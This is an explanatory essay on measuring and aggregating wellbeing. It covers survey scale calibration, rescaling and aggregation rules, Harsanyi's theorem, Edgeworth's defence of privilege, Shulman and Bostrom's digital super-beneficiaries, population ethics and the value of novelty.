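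There is also a trade-off between questions that are clearly the same for everybody and questions that resemble the ones about wellbeing. A circle is equally dark for Ana and Ben, apart from differences in their eyesight and screens. But Robbins could object that this only tests how people rate circles. Benjamin and colleagues have to assume that someone who gives high numbers to circles also gives high numbers to feelings. They estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one kind of question to another. Vignettes are closer to feelings, but people may fill in the missing details from their own lives. A happy person might then imagine a happier situation and rate the vignette higher, and the adjustment would wrongly remove some of their happiness.

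The results are consistent with both worries. People's average ratings of the pictures had a correlation of only 0.12 with their ratings of their own lives. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, but researchers can't tell how much of the increase comes from a better match with feelings and how much from people projecting their own lives into the stories.

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes open evaluations of research, asked two wellbeing researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, to assess the paper. Both gave it 95 out of 100 overall (The Unjournal, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being*, 2025).

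Kaiser, who co-wrote the study of uneven survey scales with Lepinteur, thinks the paper doesn't emphasise its most important result, which is that differences in scale use barely affected the estimates of what correlates with life satisfaction. This is good news for happiness research if it holds up. Kaiser wants to see the method compared with older ones and tested in other countries and on more traditional survey samples. Prati's main concern is that large surveys have room for two or three extra questions at most, and nobody yet knows how well the adjustment works with so few. The team replied that they would consider this question in particular when revising the paper.

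Notes from a workshop held by The Unjournal also mention the encouraging possibility that changes in wellbeing are more comparable than levels. The formula shows why. If Ben's answer rises from 57 to 59, his shifter affects both answers equally, so it drops out of the difference. His stretcher remains, so a gain of 2 on his scale is still a gain of 4 on the common one. Comparing changes therefore removes only the shifter, which is the easier of the two problems when adding up gains.

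### Plant's conditions and a pilot survey

Plant sets out four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for adding and comparing people's answers:

- Feelings come in intensities, so that one can be stronger than another by a certain amount.
- Equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in the feeling.
- Each person's scale keeps the same meaning over time.
- Different people's scales have the same meaning at any one time.

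If feelings have no intensities, adding them up makes no sense. The other conditions can be partly met, and researchers may be able to correct for the shortfall. For example, *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using people's re-ratings of their past to correct for drift in their scales.

Researchers often set the last condition aside, arguing that differences between people are random and cancel out in a large sample. Plant replies that this isn't guaranteed. Cultures may differ in how they use a scale, and a difference shared by a whole country doesn't cancel out however many of its citizens take part. Even if the differences are random, the steps on the scale may still be unequal.

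Plant nevertheless gives a reason to expect that people use scales in the same way. Survey respondents want to be understood, so they try to use the scale as they expect others to. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem by asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant suggests that the equivalent for a survey scale is to let 0 and 10 stand for the lowest and highest levels that people reach in practice, with equal steps in between. If everyone did this, their answers would be comparable without adjustment. Plant tentatively concludes that the evidence broadly supports all four conditions, though there isn't much of it.

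Some evidence from the Happier Lives Institute's pilot survey goes against this suggestion. Most respondents took a 10 to mean either the most satisfied they could be or the most satisfied any human could be. Under a quarter gave any other answer, such as the most satisfied anyone has ever been, which is closest to Plant's proposal. Only 70% used the same kind of standard for 0 as for 10. Still, the groups who chose each of the two popular meanings of 10 reported similar average satisfaction, and some respondents may never have thought about the ends of the scale until the institute asked.

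People also disagreed about scales for things with objective units. On average, an income of about £177,000 counted as a 10, but the standard deviation was £278,000, so some people must have had enormous incomes in mind. They agreed more about height, where a 10 averaged 197 centimetres with a standard deviation of 17. Tall people showed no obvious tendency to set the top of the height scale higher than short people did, and neither did rich people with the income scale. If satisfaction works the same way, much of the disagreement will cancel out in an average of thousands of people, but not in a comparison between two.

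The pilot also tested possible calibration questions. At least 93% of people put the pictures in the right order, for instance from the lightest circle to the darkest. One set of vignettes described circumstances such as income, marriage and back pain, and about 78% of people ranked them as their author intended. The institute wrote a new set that included more about how the people in them felt, and everyone who saw it ranked the vignettes as intended. Agreement on the order is a good sign, but it doesn't show that people imagined the same amount of satisfaction.

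The institute accepts that nobody can directly test whether people understand these questions in the same way. To compare groups, researchers need only assume that differences in understanding are unrelated to the characteristics they study, such as income or health. Robbins's objection still applies to this assumption, but calibration replaces an untestable claim about how much Ana and Ben enjoy their lives with a more modest claim about how they read a question. The institute plans to check whether pictures, vignettes and ratings of height and income lead to the same corrections, which would make the assumption more credible, but its pilot was too small to show whether they do.

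### Rescaling without calibration questions

A designer could also skip calibration and fix the size of everyone's points by a rule, such as counting noticeable steps or giving everyone the same range or variance.

#### Counting noticeable steps

Edgeworth's unit of pleasure is the smallest increase that a person can notice. We can use it to compare people's enjoyment if each such step counts the same whoever feels it. Researchers could find the size of Ben's steps by offering him pairs of very similar experiences, such as two drinks of slightly different sweetness, and asking which is more pleasant. The smallest difference he reliably detects is one step. His enjoyment of a design is then the number of steps between it and a neutral experience.

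Suppose 0 is neutral for both people, each of Ana's points contains 2 noticeable steps, and each of Ben's contains 5. Design X scores 8 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 41 and design Y scores 6 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 42, so Y ranks higher. If each of Ben's points contained only 3 steps, X would rank higher, by 31 to 30.

This rule doesn't depend on how people use numbers, since they only have to say which of two experiences is better. It also doesn't depend on which designs are available. But people can get better at telling pleasures apart without enjoying them more. Someone who trains as a wine taster learns to notice finer differences between wines, so the rule would count the same glass for more even if it gave them no more pleasure.

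Edgeworth treats steps as equal because a larger one would contain a smaller noticeable one, but this reasoning also applies only within one mind. Ana can't feel Ben's steps, so each of hers could be twice as pleasant as each of his without either of them noticing.

#### Giving everyone the same range

Zero-to-one scaling sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Every other option gets a score of

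(rating − worst) / (best − worst).

Ana's ratings of 8, 6 and 3 for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.6 and 0. Ben's ratings of 5, 6 and 5.5 become 0, 1 and 0.5. The totals are 1 for X, 1.6 for Y and 0.5 for Z, so Y wins. Ana's ratings span 5 points and Ben's span 1, so the rule in effect counts one of Ben's points as much as five of Ana's.

Rescaling is attractive because it removes the effect of people shifting or stretching their ratings. If Ben doubled all his ratings or added 3 to them, his rescaled scores would stay the same. Rescaling also gives everyone equal influence, which many people would consider fair.

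However, zero-to-one scaling ignores how much is at stake for each person. For example, in one design Ana is in constant pain and Ben's front door is his favourite colour. In another, otherwise identical design, Ana is well and Ben's door is his second favourite colour. Zero-to-one scaling gives the two designs the same score.

The other weakness is that the result depends on the list of options. Suppose a fourth design, W, is added, which Ana rates 3 and Ben rates 0. Ben puts it last, and Ana puts it joint last with Z. Ben's ratings now run from 0 to 6, so his scores become 0.83 for X, 1 for Y, 0.92 for Z and 0 for W. Ana's scores for the original designs don't change. The totals are now 1.83 for X and 1.6 for Y, so X wins, although neither person enjoys X or Y any more or less than before. Anyone who wanted X could make it win by adding a design that would be terrible for Ben.

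#### Giving everyone the same variance

Variance scaling takes all of a person's ratings into account instead of just the highest and lowest. The score for each option is

(rating − the person's average) / the person's standard deviation.

Ana's three ratings average 5.67, with a standard deviation of 2.05. Ben's average 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The totals are −0.09 for X, 1.39 for Y and −1.30 for Z, so Y ranks first again. A total below zero means only that a design is worse than average for these people.

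Using every rating makes the result less dependent on the two extremes, which helps when one of them is a mistake. Like zero-to-one scaling, the rule also removes the effects of people shifting or stretching the scale, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating all their ratings in proportion. Benjamin and colleagues object to methods of this kind because they treat a person who compresses the scale the same as a person who really does feel much the same about everything. For example, Ben's ratings for X, Y and Z are all between 5 and 6. Stretching them corrects a distortion if he compresses the scale, but introduces one if he hardly minds which design he lives in.

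Design W causes a problem here too, because it raises the standard deviation of Ben's ratings to 2.41 and changes the totals to 1.78 for X and 1.25 for Y. Near-copies also cause a problem. If the original list contained ten versions of Z instead of one, one of Ben's points would be worth about 7.6 of Ana's rather than 5, even though nobody had proposed anything new.

| Rule | What one of Ben's points is worth in Ana's points | Best design | The same, after adding W | Best design, after adding W |
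|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 1 | X | 1 | X |
| Noticeable steps (5 to Ana's 2) | 2.5 | Y | 2.5 | Y |
| Same range | 5 | Y | 0.83 | X |
| Same variance | 5.0 | Y | 0.88 | X |

#### Fixing the list of options

One way to stop people from manipulating the result is to rescale against a fixed set of lives, such as all the lives a person could possibly have, rather than just the designs under discussion. A life as bad as W would already be in the set, so proposing it would change nothing. The people who told the Happier Lives Institute that 10 meant the most satisfied they themselves could become set the top of their scale in a similar way.

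But somebody has to decide which lives are possible, and nobody has experienced more than a few of them. New technology would keep adding to the set, so the exchange rate between two people could change whenever someone invented a new pleasure. The rule would also give every being the same range, even one with a much greater capacity for pleasure than a human.

Equal ranges are easier to defend as a way of sharing influence than as a measurement. Someone who thinks Ana and Ben should have an equal say in the choice of design, regardless of who feels more strongly, has a reason to use zero-to-one scaling even if Ana's and Ben's ranges of enjoyment differ. But the total is then closer to the result of a vote than to an amount of enjoyment.

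#### Choosing when the exchange rate is uncertain

Some choices don't depend on the exchange rate. Ana and Ben both enjoy Y more than Z, so Y is better than Z whatever their points are worth. To choose between X and Y, the designer only needs to know whether one of Ben's points is worth more than two of Ana's, in which case Y is better. On Benjamin and colleagues' estimates, differences in scale use alone would make this true for about 6% of randomly chosen pairs of people, which favours X.

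Ben's narrow range of ratings makes Y somewhat more likely to be better than that figure suggests. In the same data, people who bunched their answers to the calibration questions also tended to bunch their answers about their own lives. The correlation was 0.12 for the pictures and 0.46 for the vignettes, so bunched ratings are some, but not strong, evidence of a compressed scale. Ben could answer a few hundred calibration questions to narrow the uncertainty. If his stretcher were close to Ana's, the designer would have good reason to think he really feels much the same about all three designs.

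## Adding enjoyment up across people

Suppose calibration has worked well enough that a point of enjoyment is the same size for everyone and 0 is neutral. A designer still needs an aggregation rule to turn everyone's scores into a ranking of futures. The table shows three possible futures for the same three people.

| Future | Scores | Sum | Average | Sum of square roots | Product | Worst-off person |
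|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 9, 1 | **19** | **6.3** | 7.0 | 81 | 1 |
| Q | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 6.0 | **7.3** | **192** | 4 |
| R | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 125 | **5** |

P has the highest sum and the highest average, which always rank options in the same order when the number of people stays the same. But one person in P is barely above neutral, and many people would accept a slightly lower total to avoid that.

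Adding the square roots of people's scores instead of the scores themselves is one way to give extra weight to the worse off, an approach known as prioritarianism. Raising a person's score from 1 to 4 adds 1 to its square root, and so does raising it from 4 to 9, so 3 points near the bottom count for as much as 5 points higher up. The choice of the square root is arbitrary. A curve that gave much less extra weight to the worse off would put P first again, and one that gave them enough extra weight would put R first.

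Ranking futures by the level of the worst-off person gives no weight to anyone else, so R would still come first if P were changed to 10, 10 and 4.9.

Multiplying people's enjoyment together also favours equality. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Gustav Fechner used the product to illustrate fair distribution. Of all the ways to divide 12 into two parts, 6 and 6 have the largest product, 36. Under this rule, doubling one person's enjoyment is worth the same whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 8.

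The product has the practical advantage that its ranking of designs doesn't depend on the exchange rate between people. If all of one person's scores should be three times as high, correcting them triples every product and leaves the order unchanged. But moving a person's neutral point can change the order. For Ana and Ben in the last section, design X has a product of 8 × 5 = 40 and design Y has 6 × 6 = 36. If Ben's neutral point is actually at 4 on his scale, the products become 8 × 1 = 8 and 6 × 2 = 12, so Y comes first. The rule also fails when people are at or below neutral. One person at 0 makes the whole product 0, and two people at −3 have a product of 9, the same as two people at 3.

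### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that wellbeing should be added up across people, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding it up in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

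The argument concerns prospects, which may involve risk, for a fixed group of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person meets the conditions of expected utility theory. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, such as transitivity and independence.
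- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall meets the same conditions.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The first premise lets us give each person a numerical utility for every outcome, so that a gamble's value to them is its probability-weighted average utility. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow the sum of these utilities, once each person's scale has a suitable unit.

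A small example shows why the premises rule out any bonus for equality. Suppose Cara and Dan can either have a utility of 5 each for certain, or flip a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The flip has an expected utility of 5 for each of them, so by the Pareto principle it is exactly as good overall as the equal outcome. Suppose also that it makes no difference which of them gets the 10. Then the two possible results of the flip are equally good, and by independence the flip is exactly as good as either of them. So giving Cara 10 and Dan 0 is as good as giving them 5 each.

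*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allows some people's utilities to count more than others', so the assumption that Cara and Dan are interchangeable is an addition to it. In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses between futures with an equal chance of being anyone in them. In the example at the start, the observer would expect 6.3 in P, 6 in Q and 5 in R, and so would choose P. The philosopher John Rawls thought people in a similar position would look only at the worst place they might end up in, and so would choose R. Rawls's rule is so cautious that an observer following it would turn down a future in which a million people are at 9 and one is at 4.9 if the alternative was everyone at 5.

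#### Objections to the premises

The mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem is sound, so critics have to reject a premise or dispute what the conclusion means. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* also treats the assumptions as open to debate, but not the reasoning from them.

One objection is about fairness. If Cara and Dan both need the last dose of a medicine, the second premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than just giving it to Cara. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Dan a chance. Greaves cites the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt that an overall ranking has to meet the conditions of expected utility theory. A defender of Harsanyi could answer that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for Dan, so his utility should be lower when Cara gets the dose without a toss. This answer preserves the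 premise, but the designer would then have to measure how unfairly people have been treated as well as how much they enjoy their lives.

The Pareto principle conflicts with valuing equality. Suppose one coin flip gives Cara and Dan either 10 each or 0 each, and another gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person faces the same odds in both, so the two flips are equally good under the principle. Yet the first is certain to end in equality and the second in extreme inequality. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont raise a separate worry that people are authorities on their own tastes but not on the facts. If everyone favours a gamble only because they have misjudged the odds, their agreement is a poor reason to take it.

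#### What Harsanyi's numbers measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept for the sake of argument that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but they deny that this makes it a sum of wellbeing. These utilities come from rankings of gambles, so they reflect both how good an outcome is for someone and the degree of risk aversion in the ranking. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their enjoyment. A coin flip between 9 and 0 units of enjoyment then has an expected utility of 1.5, the same as a certain 2.25 units. Adding up these utilities gives the square-root column of the table, where Q ranks first. A prioritarian about enjoyment can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises.

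Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, the meaning of words like "wellbeing" settled the order of better and worse but not a numerical scale. Harsanyi was therefore free to fix the scale with gambles, and his critics can't point to a more basic quantity that he failed to add up. That seems a good answer for utilitarianism in general. It is less helpful to a hedonist with readings from something like a hedonimeter, because those readings would already measure how much larger one gain in enjoyment is than another. The hedonist would still have to explain why two people's chances should be valued in proportion to their enjoyment.

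The weights are also a problem because a weight means nothing on its own. If we multiply Ben's utilities by three, we have to divide his weight by three to keep the same overall ranking. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) presents Sen's objection that nobody can determine the weights independently of the utilities they apply to. The philosopher John Broome turns this into a method of comparing people. According to Nebel, Broome holds that when we judge whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we also judge which benefit is larger. A designer who used this method would have to decide whose gain mattered more before comparing the gains, although the comparison was supposed to help with that decision.

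### Edgeworth's defence of privilege

If the goal is to maximize total enjoyment, it doesn't matter who has each unit of it, so resources should go wherever they produce the most enjoyment. Whether this leads to equality depends on how much people differ in the enjoyment they get from the same resources.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, assumed that people have equal capacity for happiness. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* describes his reasons. Nobody can reliably measure people's general capacity, and one person's special sensitivity to music may balance another's to food, so equal capacity is the best available guess. Bentham also held that each extra pound adds less happiness than the one before. Together, these claims imply that an equal division of wealth produces the most happiness, although Bentham thought that redistributing property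 would cause fear and disappointment.

Edgeworth kept the claim that each extra pound adds less enjoyment, but dropped the claim that everyone has the same capacity for enjoyment. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he imagined giving everyone enough to reach a neutral level of enjoyment, then handing out the rest in small portions, each to whoever would gain most from it. The people most capable of enjoyment get every portion at first, but each portion adds less than the last, until someone less capable would gain as much from the next. He compared the problem to sharing fuel among engines of different efficiency.

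Suppose Cara gets 2√*x* units of enjoyment from *x* units of resources, Dan gets √*y* from *y*, and there are 100 units to share. Extra resources add enjoyment at a rate of 1/√*x* per unit for Cara and 1/(2√*y*) for Dan. Total enjoyment is highest when these rates are equal, since otherwise moving some resources from one person to the other would raise it. This gives √*x* = 2√*y*, so *x* = 4*y*. Cara gets 80 units and Dan gets 20.

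Cara's enjoyment is then 17.9 and Dan's is 4.5, a total of 22.4. With 50 units each, they would have had 14.1 and 7.1, a total of 21.2. The unequal split raises the total by about 5% but cuts Dan's enjoyment by more than a third.

With these curves, the ratio of the shares is the square of the ratio of the capacities, so small differences in capacity become large differences in resources. If Cara's factor is 100 instead of 2, she should get 10,000 times as much as Dan, or 99.99% of the 100 units. The other rules divide the units quite differently.

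| Rule | Cara's share if her factor is 2 | Cara's share if her factor is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 80 | 99.99 |
| Highest sum of square roots | 61.4 | 95.6 |
| Highest product | 50 | 50 |
| Highest level for the worst-off | 20 | 0.01 |

Giving extra weight to the worse off reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Cara's factor doesn't affect which division has the highest product, because doubling it doubles the product for every division. The worst-off rule has the opposite problem from the sum. It gives nearly everything to Dan, who gets so little enjoyment from it that both end up at about 10, although the same resources could have put Cara at 1,000. Under that rule, someone who is extremely hard to please can use up a whole society's wealth.

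Edgeworth used the argument to defend the hierarchy around him. He thought capacity for pleasure rose with evolution, and saw supposed differences in capacity as a utilitarian ground for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". In his view, skilled people could deserve higher pay for more agreeable work because they would enjoy the money more. He thought men had a greater capacity for happiness than women, but that women's finer sense of beauty justified certain luxuries and attentions. Instead of equal suffrage, he preferred to give extra votes to people with a greater capacity for happiness. He also concluded that everyone below some level of capacity should have no children, and suggested emigration or celibate monasteries for them.

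Edgeworth's conclusions rest mostly on claims about who enjoys most, for which he had very little evidence, and hardly at all on the mathematics. He admitted that some of his applications depended on supposed differences instead of measured ones, and that his remarks about women took account of existing opinions "whether true or false". The reformer William Thompson argued that differences in capacity came from education. Edgeworth replied that what was known about heredity had made this view untenable. If Thompson was right, the rich seemed more capable of refined pleasures because they had received more of the means to develop that capacity, so the evidence used to justify their privileges was partly a result of those privileges.

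Modern survey data wouldn't support his claim either. A group that reports more enjoyment may just give higher ratings for the same enjoyment, and a group with more money may enjoy more without having a greater capacity. To show a difference in capacity, a study would have to compare, on a calibrated scale, how much enjoyment the two groups get from the same resources.

Baccini argues that Edgeworth built inequality into his system from the start. In an 1877 book, Edgeworth wrote that sound utilitarianism never meant a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, to "count for one", and then applied the same kind of weighting to human beings. But the book also gives an example in which the less sophisticated beings could produce more total happiness. A hundred philosophers would have more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, yet the food that keeps a hundred monkeys healthy might not feed twenty philosophers.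 The monkeys would then have the higher total unless each philosopher enjoyed life at least five times as much as a monkey. With limited resources, the total depends on enjoyment per unit of resources, and beings that need few resources can produce more enjoyment per unit than sophisticated ones.

### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974, Nozick described an extreme version of the problem with his "utility monster", a being that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If the goal is the highest total enjoyment, everyone should sacrifice themselves to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and for a long time philosophers could treat the monster as a fantasy.

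In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that something like a utility monster could exist. They use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Their candidates are digital minds, meaning conscious AI systems, which they assume are possible.

#### How digital minds could become super-beneficiaries

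Digital minds could have far more total wellbeing than humans, and some of the reasons hold on almost any account of wellbeing. Software is easy to copy, so a few digital minds could become billions within a fraction of a human lifetime. They could also be much cheaper to keep alive, since they don't need food, housing or medicine. In one illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. Digital minds could also run much faster than human brains and so have more experience per year.

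Hedonists measure well-being by pleasure, and a digital mind could spend more of its time in pleasure than a human does, without the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment. Its pleasures might also be more intense. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave animals stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. The designer of a digital mind would not have to keep that imbalance.

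On desire theories of well-being, designers could produce well-being by creating minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. A theory could exclude silly desires, but designers could then choose desires for love and knowledge and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Designers could also give minds stronger desires, but this is less certain to produce more well-being because the strength of desires is so hard to compare between minds. Giving every mind's desires the same total weight would prevent stronger desires from counting for more, but a thermostat might then count as much as a person.

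Digital minds could also do well on an objective list of goods, with deeper friendships, greater knowledge and a spotless moral record. Finally, human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient size for producing wellbeing. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, many tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing from the same resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

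*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly argues that copying doesn't belong on this list. A billion copies may have more total wellbeing than humanity without any of them using resources more efficiently than a human does. But a large population can make large claims on resources whether or not its members are super-beneficiaries.

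The critique also doubts that a mind would function well if it never tired of a pleasure. Such a mind might repeat the same experience forever. A hedonist could approve of that, but it would fail on a list that requires a balance of goods. The critique's most basic doubt is whether one mind's greatest possible pleasure can be more intense than another's. A commenter suggested starting with a digital copy of a human brain and making a series of changes, each of which clearly intensifies its experiences. If that worked, the final mind would feel more than the original, but it might still be impossible to say how much more.

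#### Why rejecting the sum is not enough

Someone who thinks it wrong to take people's property, however much good it would do, can refuse to sacrifice humanity to a utility monster. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary commitments to equality and liberty are enough to cause trouble. Suppose digital minds have the same right as humans to a basic income from the government. If digital minds multiply fast enough, the payment has to fall towards what one of them needs to survive, which could be too little for a human. If the government instead pays according to how much each recipient benefits, it may prefer giving a digital mind another year of life to giving a human another day. And if each mind has a vote, the digital majority controls the budget and the property laws.

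According to the critique, equal treatment has never required equal payments. Disabled people can receive benefits that others don't, and few consider this unfair, so a government could pay humans more because they need more. This answers the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't make the payments affordable if the number of claimants keeps doubling, so some limit on copying would still be necessary.

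Humans could also claim a special right to favour their own kind, as states now favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have often used similar claims to justify oppression. A right to favour one's own community would not justify favouring humans either, because digital minds might work as our advisers and assistants and be closer to us than human strangers are.

#### Dividing resources

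They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy would be enormously rich.

The 90% figure depends on how quickly human enjoyment levels off as resources increase. With the square-root curve used for Cara and Dan, 0.01% of the resources would produce only 1% of the enjoyment. If instead every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of enjoyment, cutting the human share to 0.01% undoes four of those increases. Humans would then keep 90% of the enjoyment only if total resources were 40 tenfold increases above the neutral point. The estimate is much more plausible if human enjoyment has a ceiling that people could reach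 with a tiny share of the resources. According to the critique, Bostrom himself once suggested that future people might find expensive new ways to reach very high wellbeing, which would count against a low ceiling.

Even if 90% is too optimistic, the compromise is attractive. The super-beneficiaries give up almost nothing, and 0.01% of an astronomical fortune could still make every human far richer than anyone is today. For someone unsure which aggregation rule is right, this small sacrifice avoids a disaster under any of several rules.

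The harder task is making such an arrangement last. Shulman and Bostrom test possible restrictions by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would surely limit it, for instance by setting quotas or making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. If people could clone themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their clones. The same rules could apply to digital minds without singling them out.

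Designers could also create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect human rights and property. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge the worry that choosing a mind's loyalties in advance is wrong, as many people think it would be to genetically engineer children's loyalties. They reply that a digital mind has no natural default, so its makers have to give it some preferences. That is a reasonable defence of giving minds preferences, but it doesn't make their consent good evidence that the arrangement is fair, since their makers chose what they would consent to.

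### When the number of people can vary

So far the rules have ranked futures for a fixed group. A civilisation that can create minds also has to decide how many there should be, and then the sum and the average no longer agree. If *N* is the number of people and *Q* is their average wellbeing, the main views described in *Population Ethics*, an article on utilitarianism.net, value a future as follows:

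- On the total view, its value is *N* × *Q*.
- On the average view, its value is *Q*.
- On a critical-level view, its value is *N* × (*Q* − *α*), where *α* is a level of wellbeing that a new life has to exceed to make the world better.

#### The Repugnant Conclusion

A future of 10 billion people at 9 has a total of 90 billion. A future of a trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are only just worth living, has a total of 100 billion, so it is better on the total view. However good the lives in the smaller population are, enough barely worthwhile lives would add up to more. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

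Defenders of the total view have argued that our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion is unreliable. People are bad at imagining very large numbers. They may also picture lives "barely worth living" as bad, although by definition these lives are good for the people who live them. Parfit's example, a life of nothing but muzak and potatoes, may not be worth living at all. If researchers set the neutral point too low, they will count slightly bad lives as slightly good, and the conclusion will seem worse than it is.

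Parfit also showed how hard the conclusion is to avoid. Suppose there are 100 people at 10. Adding another 100 people at 8, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have good lives. Moving all 200 to 9.2 then seems better, because it raises the total, the average and the worst-off person's level. If both judgments are right, 200 people at 9.2 are better than 100 at 10. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. Avoiding this conclusion requires denying that adding good lives is harmless, that the more equal future is better, or that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

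#### Problems with the average and with critical levels

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because adding people never makes up for a lower average. But it has other implications that are hard to accept. If the only person alive is in terrible pain, at −10, the view implies that creating a million more people at −9.9 would improve the world. It also favours one ecstatic person over ten billion who are very slightly less ecstatic.

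Judging populations by their average enjoyment can favour creating miserable people over happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If 100 people each have an enjoyment level of 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 9.8, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5.

Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if *α* is high enough. With *α* at 1, each of the trillion people at 0.1 subtracts 0.9 from the total, so their future is far worse than the smaller one. But these views also have a sadistic conclusion. With *α* at 2, adding one person at −10 subtracts 12, while adding 100 people at 1 subtracts 100, so adding the one person counts as better even though all 100 would be glad to be alive.

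Variable-value views are a more complicated alternative, on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. They resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, so they have some of the average view's problems. On critical-range views, another alternative, adding a life within a certain range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. These views can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but then the future with 10 billion flourishing people is not better than the one with a trillion, because the two are not comparable.

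None of these formulas protects humans from replacement. If ten digital minds at 100 replace a happy human at 8, the total and the average both rise, and so does the value on a critical-level view unless *α* is above about 110. One could object that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The critique points out that one can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting the strict version. Shulman and Bostrom do allow for giving existing people some extra weight, which would support reserving a share for humans.

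#### Choosing a population with limited resources

Even a very rich civilisation has a finite amount of energy and matter to divide. Suppose it shares 3,600 units equally, and a person with *x* units has a wellbeing of √*x* − 3. Each person then needs 9 units to reach neutral wellbeing.

| People | Units each | Wellbeing each | Total | Total above a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | **57** | 57 | 55 |
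| 36 | 100 | 7 | 252 | **180** |
| 100 | 36 | 3 | **300** | 100 |
| 400 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −800 |

On the average view, the best population size is one person, who gets everything. It is 36 people on the critical-level view and 100 on the total view. Even with 100 people, lives are well above barely worth living, because each additional person uses up 9 units before enjoying anything.

That changes if minds need far fewer resources. If the 3 in the formula falls to 0.03, a mind needs less than a thousandth of a unit to reach neutral, and the highest total comes from a million minds with a wellbeing of 0.03 each. Digital minds that need so little could make the Repugnant Conclusion a practical recommendation rather than a thought experiment. Someone who wants to keep the total view but reject this result could argue, in line with the Saturation View, that a million nearly identical lives shouldn't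 count in full.

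## Measuring novelty and discounting repeated experiences

To discount a million nearly identical lives, a designer needs a reason to think the thousandth copy is worth less than the first, a curve showing how much less, and a sameness rule for when two experiences count as the same kind. People already make these judgements about their own lives.

### Repetition within one life

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives as software and has altered his own mind so that woodwork absorbs him completely. He has carved 162,329 table legs and looks forward to reaching 200,000. Before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying. Another leg teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones didn't, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is barely experiencing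 time.

When people get bored they usually enjoy things less, and a measure of their enjoyment already includes that loss. Discounting an experience because it is repetitive would count the loss twice, unless repetition is also bad in itself. Peer is never bored by making table legs, and a hedonimeter would record high enjoyment for him, so anyone who objects to his life has to think repetition is bad in itself.

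Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) tries to identify which kinds of repetition are bad. Nobody should get bored with breathing, because it is too simple to vary and everything else depends on it. A scientist shouldn't get bored with changing beliefs in response to evidence either, because that habit leaves room for endless different discoveries. Novelty matters for activities in between, such as playing a level of Super Mario Brothers, and making the pixels a slightly different colour each time wouldn't make the level new.

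Yudkowsky imagines aliens whose rules for what counts as the same experience differ from ours. If a new shade of pixel were enough to keep them interested, most of their civilisation would seem repetitive to us. Aliens with a coarser rule than ours might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to look at any more.

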